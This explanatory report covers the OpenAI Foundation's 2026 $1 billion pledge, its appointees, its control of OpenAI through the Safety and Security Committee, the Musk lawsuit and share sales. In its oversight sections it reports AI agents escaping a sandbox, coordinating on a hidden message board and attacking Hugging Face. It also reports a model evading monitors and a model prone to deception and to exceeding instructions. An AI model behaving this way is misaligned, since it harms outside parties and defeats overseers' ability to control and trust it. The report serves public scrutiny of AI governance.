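# The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion pledge of March 2026

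## What was announced in March 2026 and who announced it

The OpenAI Foundation is a US nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and gives money to outside causes. On 24 March 2026 it announced that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in medical research, responses to AI's effect on jobs, protection against AI's dangers, and support for local communities. It also named five people to run its programs and operations. The same nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024, so $1 billion in a year would be roughly 130 times as much.

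"Foundation" usually means a charity that mainly pays for other people's work. It usually does so through grants, which is money that a university, a clinic or a local charity receives for a stated purpose and does not have to repay. The OpenAI Foundation is unusual because almost all its wealth is a stake in a single company, which it also governs.

### The nonprofit before 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission, as the Foundation now words it, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". AGI here means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm and moved its operations there. After that, the nonprofit's own budget was tiny.

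Beaty (2026) summarized the public tax filings of OpenAI's nonprofit for the Associated Press in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. The filings list $51 million in expenses in 2018 and $3.3 million in 2019. They show that in 2024 the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions and made $7.6 million in grants. It entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

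Much of the steep drop in the nonprofit's spending after 2018 probably reflects research moving to the for-profit arm. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* describes the nonprofit as having gone "effectively dormant as a grantmaker" in 2019, but the $51 million was the total expense of a working research lab, and it does not show how much, if any, went to grants. The 2024 grants are a better baseline than that total for judging the new promise.

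Brian Mittendorf, who teaches accounting and public affairs at Ohio State University and specializes in nonprofits, told Beaty that tax forms give a poor picture of OpenAI's activities. Readers focus on the money, he said, when an equally important question is "whether the product they are developing is serving humanity". On this view, the size of OpenAI's grant budget does not prove whether it is keeping to its mission.

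OpenAI began to revive its nonprofit in 2025. It convened a temporary advisory board, which included the labor leader Dolores Huerta, to give nonbinding guidance on the nonprofit's philanthropy. The advisers recommended that OpenAI give the nonprofit far more resources and consult widely with communities about how AI was affecting them. In October 2025, OpenAI completed its recapitalization, a restructuring negotiated with regulators. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit's board kept control of the business, and the nonprofit received a stake that OpenAI then valued at $130 billion. That month, the Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience, without setting a deadline for spending the money. AI resilience is its name for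 building society's capacity to withstand the harms of more capable AI.

In December 2025 the Foundation announced its first grants after the restructuring, $40.5 million for community-based nonprofits. That was more than five times what it gave in all of 2024, but only about a twenty-fifth of the $1 billion that, three months later, it said it expected to provide.

### The wording of the announcement

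The March announcement took the form of a short note by Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board. Taylor was once co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, now runs the AI startup Sierra, and also sits on the board of the company that the Foundation controls. The central sentence of Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, is that over the next year "the Foundation expects to invest at least $1 billion" across four areas:

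- life sciences and curing diseases, beginning with Alzheimer's disease, open health data and deadly diseases that attract too little funding;
- jobs and economic impact, where the Foundation had so far only begun talks with unions, small business owners, economists and others;
- AI resilience, with a first focus on children and young people, biological threats and the safety of AI models;
- community programs, continuing a fund for local nonprofits that the Foundation had opened in 2025.

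Taylor did not say how the money would be divided among the four areas, and named no recipients. The plans were also at very different stages. Taylor listed lines of research for Alzheimer's, but on jobs said only that the Foundation intended to "deploy substantial resources" and promised details within weeks.

Taylor wrote that the $1 billion "includes early investments toward" the earlier $25 billion commitment. An unstated part of it therefore counts toward both pledges, and adding the two figures would count that part twice. The Next Web took Taylor to mean that the whole billion was a first installment. That cannot be right if the October terms still hold, because the $25 billion was for curing diseases and AI resilience, while the $1 billion also has to cover jobs and community programs.

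Most reporters used firmer words than Taylor had. Reuters wrote on the day that OpenAI had "committed to investing" the money. Beaty's report, one version of which was published as *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), said that the Foundation had "pledged Tuesday to grant out $1 billion", dropping "at least" and changing "invest" to "grant". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) still described the spending as an aim, but moved the deadline from late March 2027, a year after the announcement, to the end of 2026. The Next Web went on to describe a "$1 billion-per-year philanthropy", though Taylor had spoken of only one year.

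News outlets also described the purpose of the money differently. Fortune's headline on Beaty's report tied it to jobs that AI might destroy. TechRadar's *'AI will also present new threats to society'* (2026) opens by assigning all of it to cures for disease and gives the full list of areas only further down. Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion* (2026) says the money is for biological threats and economic disruption.

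These differences matter to anyone checking whether the Foundation keeps its word. "Expects" signals a forecast, which a donor can miss without breaking a promise. "Invest" is also imprecise. In business it means buying something in the hope of a return, but charities often use it for any spending they think worthwhile. Bloomberg Law reported the Foundation as saying that the investments would come "through external grants and programs", which partly justifies the Associated Press's "grant". However, "programs" could also include workshops, training and other things that the Foundation runs itself.

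The Foundation has since used similarly cautious wording to Taylor's. *Come build the OpenAI Foundation*, a later call for job applicants, describes the $1 billion as "our goal" and adds that the Foundation is "well on [its] way". It names AI resilience, life sciences, and AI for civil society and philanthropy as areas for the money. Jobs and economic impact, one of Taylor's original four areas, is missing, but the list is introduced with "including" and so may not be complete. "Pledge" is a fair everyday word for Taylor's announcement, because people will reasonably plan around a sum and a period published by the chair of a charity's board, but it implies more than Taylor wrote.

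### Altman's warning

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a member of the Foundation's board, posted about the plans on X the same day. He wrote that AI would help discover new science, such as cures for diseases, which he called "perhaps the most important way to increase quality of life long-term". He then warned, in a passage TechRadar reproduced, that "AI will also present new threats to society that we have to address." He wrote that "no company can sufficiently mitigate these on their own" and called for "a society-wide response".

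Altman named three concerns: "novel bio threats", meaning new biological dangers such as an engineered disease; "a massive and fast change to the economy"; and "extremely capable models causing complex emergent effects across society". He ended the list with "and more". TechRadar noted that he did not explain what the emergent effects might be.

Altman's tone was much darker than Taylor's. Taylor almost always wrote of "challenges" and used the word "threats" only for biology. On the economy, Taylor expected "challenges as well as opportunities", while Altman expected upheaval. Both texts accompanied the same plan, but Altman's gives the clearer reason for it. An AI company can test a model or withhold its release, but it cannot detect an outbreak in a distant city or support a region whose employers have stopped hiring. If the dangers are of that sort, somebody has to pay for work outside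 the AI companies.

The argument is weak in that Altman runs one of the companies whose models he was warning about, and saying that no company can deal with the dangers also passes part of the burden to everyone else. TechRadar read the post as turning AI safety "from a tech problem into a societal one", and asked who could control the technology if its makers could not. The article also puts "no company can handle this alone" in quotation marks, as if Altman had written it. His sentence is narrower, because the word "sufficiently" implies that a company can still do a good deal, and it does not excuse a company from doing what it can.

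### The five appointees

In the post, Altman introduced Wojciech Zaremba as Head of AI Resilience. Zaremba co-founded OpenAI and was one of the few founders still working there. According to Business Today, Altman called it "critical" to change how the world thinks about safety to include "a resilience-style approach", and said that Zaremba had many ideas for "a new kind of AI safety". Zaremba had already argued publicly that rival AI labs should test one another's models. *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) reported that he was using *House on Fire*, the epidemiologist William Foege's memoir of the campaign to eradicate smallpox, as a guidebook for the new job. In June 2026 Zaremba wrote that "no general purpose technology ever made itself safe", as quoted in Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

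Jacob Trefethen, the new Head of Life Sciences and Curing Diseases, was the only program head with experience in large-scale grantmaking. He came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, where he oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants. His projects included omega-3 for malnourished children, sickle-cell screening and work on a vaccine against strep A. He says this bacterium kills 600,000 people a year.

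The Foundation hired Trefethen to fund health, his own field, so his appointment is better evidence about how it may choose medical grants than about its view of AI risk. He has long favored neglected problems. Some reporters still saw a political meaning in the hire, because Coefficient Giving is a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where a given sum does the most good. Many of the movement's members worry about catastrophe from AI, and it has at times clashed with OpenAI. The Next Web remarked that the community "most vocal about catastrophic AI risk" was now helping to distribute OpenAI's money.

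Anna Makanju joined the OpenAI Foundation in mid-April as Head of AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy. She had worked on national security at the Pentagon and the National Security Council, then worked at SpaceX and Facebook before running global policy and later global impact at OpenAI. Her job is to help charities and other philanthropic organizations use AI. Inside Philanthropy describes the program as focused more on bringing AI tools and training to nonprofits than on making grants.

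The other two appointees run the organization itself. Robert Kaiden became chief financial officer after senior posts at the accounting firm Deloitte, at Twitter and at the travel company Inspirato. Jeff Arnold, an early member of OpenAI who has held leadership roles at Oracle and Dropbox, became director of operations, responsible for building the systems the Foundation would need as it grew.

Three of the five, then, had worked at OpenAI. Taylor named nobody to lead the work on jobs and economic impact.

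### The missing executive director

Taylor also wrote that the board was looking for an executive director to oversee all the grantmaking. Three months later the post was still empty, and Inside Philanthropy called it "the most important hire OpenAI hasn't made". The Foundation appears to have named no one by early December 2026, more than eight months into the year Taylor had mentioned.

The OpenAI Foundation did hire other staff in the meantime. In its call for applicants, it advertised more than 20 roles and described its team as "still small". One was for a Head of Grant Operations, who would build the systems for making grants "at a new scale in philanthropy", and another was for someone to lead the Alzheimer's program. A handful of experienced people can approve large grants, and the Foundation began announcing them in the spring. But with the year already under way, it was still recruiting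 the staff needed to check applicants, write agreements and follow up on results.

The Foundation has no executive director, so no single person ranks between the program heads and the board. The board therefore decides the Foundation's direction, and as of June 2026 all but one of its directors also had a vote on the company's board.

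## How the Foundation controls OpenAI and its mission

The OpenAI Foundation has two ways to serve its mission: governing the company and giving money. Taylor's $1 billion pledge concerns only the giving. The Foundation could spend all of it well and still fail at governing, for instance by letting the company release a dangerous model.

Much of what the public knows about the Foundation's governing powers comes from its agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In October 2025, after obtaining 20 commitments, they agreed not to oppose a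 revised version, the recapitalization.

### The powers the attorneys general secured

The Foundation's basic power is over the company's board. In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the Foundation alone would appoint the company's directors and could remove them. Both powers come with a special class of shares, Class N, and last as long as the Foundation keeps those shares.

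Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out. The statement was written by a group of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the original plan. Shareholders may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the shares at the time, so if every share carries one vote, the other owners would have needed about 90% of their own votes to reach two-thirds without it. Investors could hardly remove a board that the Foundation supported, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

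The company also needs the Foundation's written consent before it changes its stated mission, sells major assets or creates most new kinds of shares that vote on directors. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any serious weakening of its Class N rights.

In most decisions the company's directors may balance profit against the mission, as in any PBC, but on safety and security they must consider only the mission. If testers found that a model could help a novice build a weapon, the directors could not weigh the revenue from an early launch against that danger. They could weigh revenue against the mission when setting prices or deciding what to lobby for, and Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not cover lobbying. OpenAI has not published how it decides what counts as "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell exactly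 what the rule covers.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board handles day-to-day oversight. It began in May 2024 as a group that advised the full board, and OpenAI (2024) listed Altman as a member. That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and Altman left the committee.

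According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The agreement with California also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

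Bonta and Jennings wrote explicitly about halting releases. The SSC oversees development as well as deployment, but they did not specify whether it may stop a training run or the company's own use of an unreleased model. The omission could matter a great deal because a capable model can do damage before its release.

Another condition is that a majority of the company's directors must be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board itself decides whether a director has such a conflict. Directors need to be independent of management, not of the Foundation, so someone who sits on both the company's and the Foundation's boards can qualify.

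OpenAI agreed that the company would publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, so that the attorneys general can check on these arrangements. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. A court in San Francisco would settle any dispute over the California agreement.

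### Two boards with mostly the same people

By September 2026, nine people sat on both boards, including Taylor, who chairs both, and Altman, the only company executive among them. Until that month, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors was therefore held largely by those same directors.

One advantage of overlap is that directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is doing without relying on its managers to tell them. But their duties in the two roles differ, because as Foundation directors they must serve the mission and the public, not investors. Not For Private Gain argued that even conscientious people would struggle to keep the roles separate. It added that if most of the directors put the company first, the power to appoint and dismiss directors would mainly protect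 them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

The attorneys general tried to reduce the problem partly by requiring directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. It is a little odd for an officer of the company to teach the Foundation's directors when to put the company second, though involving outside lawyers may help.

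Jennings and Bonta also required OpenAI to add a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board, and gave it one year from the recapitalization, until late October 2026, to do so. The first was Kolter, who as chair of the SSC had to stay off the company's board but could observe its meetings and receive the information its directors get.

In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) objected that each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer, which could give them a reason to favor the business. It also noted that OpenAI had yet to name a second Foundation-only director, though the deadline was approaching.

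### Paul Christiano's appointment

Later in September the Foundation named Paul Christiano. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and went on to advise the US government's center for testing advanced AI.

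The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the SSC, and would be a "non-voting observer" on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported instead that he was joining both boards. The Foundation's own description is the better authority. A full seat on the company's board would have given him a vote there, but it would also have prevented him from counting as the second director whom the attorneys general required.

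As an observer, Christiano appears to count, though the wording leaves a small doubt. Jennings asked for at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the company's board. Bonta asked for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit) besides Kolter. Read strictly, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not. That reading seems unlikely to prevail, because both conditions have the same purpose and even Not For Private Gain, which was looking for breaches, had urged OpenAI to recruit someone new for the role.

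In a long public statement explaining his decision, Christiano wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" of AI in the very near term. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which implies that he expects it to rise to about 6% in each of the second and third years. He called the numbers a way of stating his beliefs and did not claim to have a model that produces precise estimates.

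Christiano's argument starts from the automation of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to do all of that research within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. Once that happens, each improvement in AI would make it better at research, leading to further improvements. Six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in almost a decade, and he believes the result would be systems far more capable than people.

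Companies train AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, by rewarding them for success. Christiano said this could teach agents to gain power, escape human control and hide what they have done whenever doing so earns more reward. He took recent incidents as evidence that the danger was no longer only theoretical. If people build such systems before alignment improves, he expects humans to lose control permanently, and he thinks most people could then die.

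He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion, and that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized its safety practices. He wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

Some other safety researchers objected, and much of their criticism concerned Christiano's independence. One critic, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that ties to the company had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to act with less integrity. The critic also argued that AI companies had largely captured the field, and that a prominent researcher on the board would find it harder to describe them honestly. The critic resigned from Constellation, an AI safety research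 center, saying that Christiano's outlook was the largest single influence on its strategy.

Others asked whether Christiano would speak out if the SSC failed. He confirmed that when he left OpenAI he had signed its standard exit agreement, which restricted criticism of the company, and that he had not discussed this publicly before. He said he held no OpenAI shares. At least one person who had raised the concern found his explanation reasonable.

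Another doubt was that the company might ignore the committee overseeing it. Several people still defended his choice, arguing that someone who takes the danger seriously should be involved. His statement was critical of the industry. The SSC now has a second member, besides Kolter, with deep technical knowledge and no vote on the company's board, which is an improvement.

OpenAI gains an expert, but this also has a downside for the public. In his government post, Christiano will stay out of everything that concerns OpenAI and all model evaluations, so the government's testing center loses his help with the work he knows best.

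### What the SSC did in 2026

When the attorneys general made their agreements, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the SSC had ever used its powers. For *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and later a co-author of Not For Private Gain's reports, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" or "just be the words on paper".

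Kolter gave a fuller answer in May 2026, when he testified under oath that the SSC had formally requested delays to models twice and had met no resistance. He said its requests for more information before a final review had also caused delays many other times. This is the best evidence that the committee has an effect. The testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes does not include which models were delayed or for how long, so it does not show how the SSC would act if a delay were very expensive.

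A harder test came that summer. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software, and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain put together a timeline from the published investigations:

- In May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents in separate sandboxes talking to one another on an improvised message board, but did not grasp its significance.
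- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test was not required.
- On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
- About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, carrying out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

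These were all safety decisions, the area where the Foundation kept its strongest powers. OpenAI has said the SSC would oversee the investigation, but by September it had not said whether anyone told the committee about the message board or the earlier escapes. If the SSC knew and let the tests continue, it showed poor judgment, and if nobody told it, the company's reporting failed. Either failure would be serious, but they would need different remedies.

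Afterward, OpenAI paused some of the training of its most advanced models for two weeks and held certain large runs for longer, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It restarted the largest run on 28 August. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level of cyberattack ability in its risk framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorized tasks, but that its reasoning had become harder to monitor and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. The SSC could have blocked the release, but neither account mentions the committee.

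Later that month the company shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task.

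The SSC has the power to make decisions of this kind, but there is no public account of its role in this one. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI with taking its duty seriously and described the decision as "seemingly unilateral". He argued that no private company should decide whether a potentially dangerous model is safe to release, since its competitors and customers give it strong reasons to release it.

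The SSC works confidentially, so the lack of public information about its role in the delay is weak evidence that it did nothing. It may have demanded the delay, approved a decision managers had already made, or learned of it afterward. Which of these happened affects how well the public is protected, because managers who hold back a model on their own initiative can change their minds under commercial pressure, but they would need the SSC's agreement to end a delay it had ordered.

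The committee may also lack the resources to oversee the company. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them with oversight, though it had hired several people to make grants. The California agreement requires the company to lend the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, so its directors are partly to blame if the SSC lacks help.

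### Did OpenAI trade a safety duty for a grant budget?

OpenAI's harshest critics say the restructuring replaced a duty to develop AI safely with a large budget for good causes. Their argument rests on four premises, some better supported than others.

The first is that the old nonprofit had to put the mission above everything else. Not For Private Gain argued in May 2025 that the structure then in force explicitly subordinated all commercial interests to the mission, and that the attorneys general could enforce this. OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. This seems to describe the rules correctly, but OpenAI may not have followed them. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen maintained in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had in effect operated as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. If so, the recapitalization gave up less protection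 for the mission in practice than the change in rules suggests.

The next premise is that the new structure narrowed this duty. That is true, as Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three structures makes clear:

| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | OpenAI's proposal of December 2024 | Structure since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
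| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appointment of directors, and approval of safety decisions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No separate right |

The table shows that the public has less protection than under the old structure but much more than under OpenAI's first proposal, which explains much of the disagreement between the two sides. Not For Private Gain itself called the result "a substantial improvement" on that proposal, and Jennings defended the deal on similar grounds. The Delaware Department of Justice said that the commitments would ensure the "ongoing primacy" of the nonprofit's safety mission throughout OpenAI. That is a fair summary of the rules on safety and security, but it leaves out the many other decisions in which directors may now weigh profit against the mission.

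Critics argue that the remaining safety powers are empty. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That goes too far, because the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days, and Kolter has since testified to two formal delays. A weaker version of the criticism has more support, since most of the directors serve both organizations, the SSC has no known staff of its own, and OpenAI has not explained what the committee did before the Hugging Face attack.

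Finally, the critics argue that OpenAI now sees the nonprofit mainly as a source of grants. Their best evidence is Taylor's testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he answered that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Because the question was about research staff, he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's whole purpose. Still, he chairs both boards, and he did not mention the committee through which the Foundation is supposed to ensure safety.

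OpenAI's replies answer only part of this criticism. Five months before the final deal, the company responded to a petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations in a letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). It said that its critics had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers pointed repeatedly to the roughly $200 billion value of the nonprofit's stake, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The size of the stake is a good answer to the claim that the charity received nothing, but not to the claim that it accepted money in place of power, because people who make the second claim would expect the sum to be large.

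The charge as plainly stated is therefore wrong. The duty to put safety first is still in writing, and the attorneys general can go to court to enforce it. The critics are right that the duty now covers fewer decisions, and they have good reason to ask whether the Foundation uses the power it kept. The company's annual report on its mission could help answer that if it includes what the SSC did and when. As of September 2026, the company had not published its first report, which was due soon.

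### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival AI business, asked a federal court to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. He had donated $38 million to the nonprofit. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, of enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated money for the purpose the donor gave it for. The Daily Journal reported that one of his lawyers, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's gifts had not been specific enough to create such a trust.

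Musk lost on 18 May 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to find that he had sued after a three-year limit had passed, Fortune (2026) reported. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust.

Both sides claimed more than that result supports. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, told reporters that the verdict confirmed the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to Michigan Public (2026). The verdict concerned a deadline and did not address Musk's motives. Musk insisted that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity and that the only question was when, but no court has found that they did.

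Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge said there was a "substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, which suggests that he would have a hard time. It is unclear whether he has filed. He had asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. His defeat left in place the company whose shares the Foundation needs to convert to cash for its grants.

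## How a share in OpenAI becomes money for grants

When the recapitalization closed in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation owned about 26% of the company, a stake OpenAI valued at $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and current and former employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. Grant recipients can't pay their expenses with shares in a private company, so the Foundation has to get cash before it can fund them.

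### The rights to more shares

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares later. The Foundation will receive them only if the company's share price is at more than ten times its starting level after 15 years, in October 2040 if the period began at the recapitalization. The price would have to grow by about 17% a year on average. The company was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, so it would need to be worth more than $5 trillion, and more still if it issues new shares.

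The higher the price is above the tenfold mark when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation receives. OpenAI gives no formula, but its description fits a common kind of warrant that gives the holder N × (P − K) / P shares, where N is the number of shares the warrant covers, P is the share price at expiry and K is the set price. If P were 10% above K, the Foundation would receive about 9% of the N shares, and if P were double K, it would receive half. If the price passed the mark in 2035 but fell back below it by 2040, the Foundation would receive nothing.

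OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but has not said how many shares the warrant covers. Mowshowitz, an AI writer and one of the harshest critics of the deal, pointed this out in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. The warrant's size matters because OpenAI presented the warrant as part of what the nonprofit received in the restructuring. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's view that a sale at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than 50% of the company.

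### The first tax filing since the restructuring

The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 gives a first idea of what the rights are worth. The nonprofit started that year with about $14 million. On 31 December it held about $140.2 billion in company equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in shares, according to the New York Times report that Slashdot quotes. The total, $167 billion, is more than Harvard University's net assets.

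If the equity was still 26% of the company, the filing implies that the whole company was worth about $539 billion. The rights, which are presumably the warrant, were worth about another 5% of that. Together the two come to about 31%, far short of the share Mowshowitz thought fair. The $26.8 billion is an estimate of what the rights, a 15-year bet, are worth today, and they could end up paying nothing or far more.

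None of the $167 billion is cash. A private company's shares have no daily market price, so their value is based on estimates and on what investors paid in the latest deal. Those investors bought a small part of the company, and nobody has offered $140 billion for the Foundation's whole stake. In a write-up of an October 2025 event, OpenAI Forum said that the nonprofit could start putting its resources to work "immediately", which was true only if it could quickly sell shares, borrow or get money from the company.

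### Ways to raise the cash

A private sale is probably the simplest route. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors including T. Rowe Price, Thrive Capital and SoftBank, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. OpenAI had been willing to let them sell up to $10.3 billion. A $1 billion sale by the Foundation would be less than a sixth of what the staff sold, so finding buyers should not be hard while investors remain keen. But buyers of private shares may want a discount, and private companies usually control who may buy. OpenAI could also buy the shares itself.

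A stock market listing would give the Foundation many more buyers and a public price. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gave its valuation at the time as $852 billion. The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026) reported that it was aiming for up to $1 trillion and could list as early as September. OpenAI said it had not settled the timing, according to Barmann's *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO* (2026). It still appears to have been private at the start of December, because the Times wrote only that the Foundation's stake had "almost certainly" gained value during the year, and a listed share price would have shown whether it had.

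A listing may also come too late for the pledge. Existing shareholders usually have to wait before they can sell, often for about six months. Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth manager's guide for the company's employees, warns them to plan for this "lock-up". If the Foundation faced a similar wait, then even with a listing in December 2026 it could not sell until after the pledge's year ends in late March 2027, unless it sold shares in the offering itself.

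After the wait, US securities rules would probably limit the Foundation's sales because it controls the company. In any three months, such an owner can usually sell no more than 1% of the company's shares or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater, unless it registers a larger sale. At a valuation of $852 billion, 1% is about $8.5 billion, so a $1 billion sale would be well below the limit.

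Borrowing against the shares would let the Foundation keep them and any later gain in their value. But it would have to pay interest, which at 6% would be $60 million a year on a $1 billion loan, more than the roughly $41 million it gave away in 2025. If the shares fell in value, lenders might also demand more collateral or early repayment, which could force the Foundation to sell shares while their price was low.

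The company could instead give the Foundation money. It already has to provide reasonable staff and technology free of charge, but that only saves the Foundation costs and does not produce cash for grants. A dividend would be expensive because the company would have to pay its other shareholders too. The Foundation owns 26% of the company, so for it to receive $1 billion, the company would have to pay out almost $4 billion while it is raising huge sums from investors to build computing capacity.

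The Foundation does not appear to have said which of these methods it has used, but it has had cash to give. A spokesperson said that it had paid out hundreds of millions of dollars over eight months, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. The spokesperson also said that the Foundation's shares would support its mission, which suggests sales but does not confirm any. The tax filing for 2026 should show which methods it used, since charities must report their proceeds from selling securities and their debts. If the Foundation files as late as it did this year, the filing may not be public until late 2027.

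The Foundation's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) does not stop it from selling its ordinary shares. Its power to appoint the company's directors comes from the separate Class N shares, so it could sell a large part of its stake and keep that power. *USD1 billion is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point in arguing for faster sales. But a smaller stake would make it somewhat easier for the other shareholders to remove directors. The detailed contracts behind the agreement might also restrict sales, and OpenAI has not published all of them.

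### How much would it have to sell?

The tax filing values the Foundation's stake at $140.2 billion, so the Foundation must sell about 0.7% of it (1 / 140.2) to raise $1 billion. The table starts from a 26% holding, leaves out the warrant and assumes that buyers pay the full price. It also shows how much of the stake the Foundation would have to sell to raise $25 billion, its larger commitment.

| Value of the stake | Part sold to raise $1 billion | Share of the company left | Part sold to raise $25 billion | Share of the company left |
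|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70.1 billion (half the filed value) | 1.43% | 25.63% | 35.7% | 16.7% |
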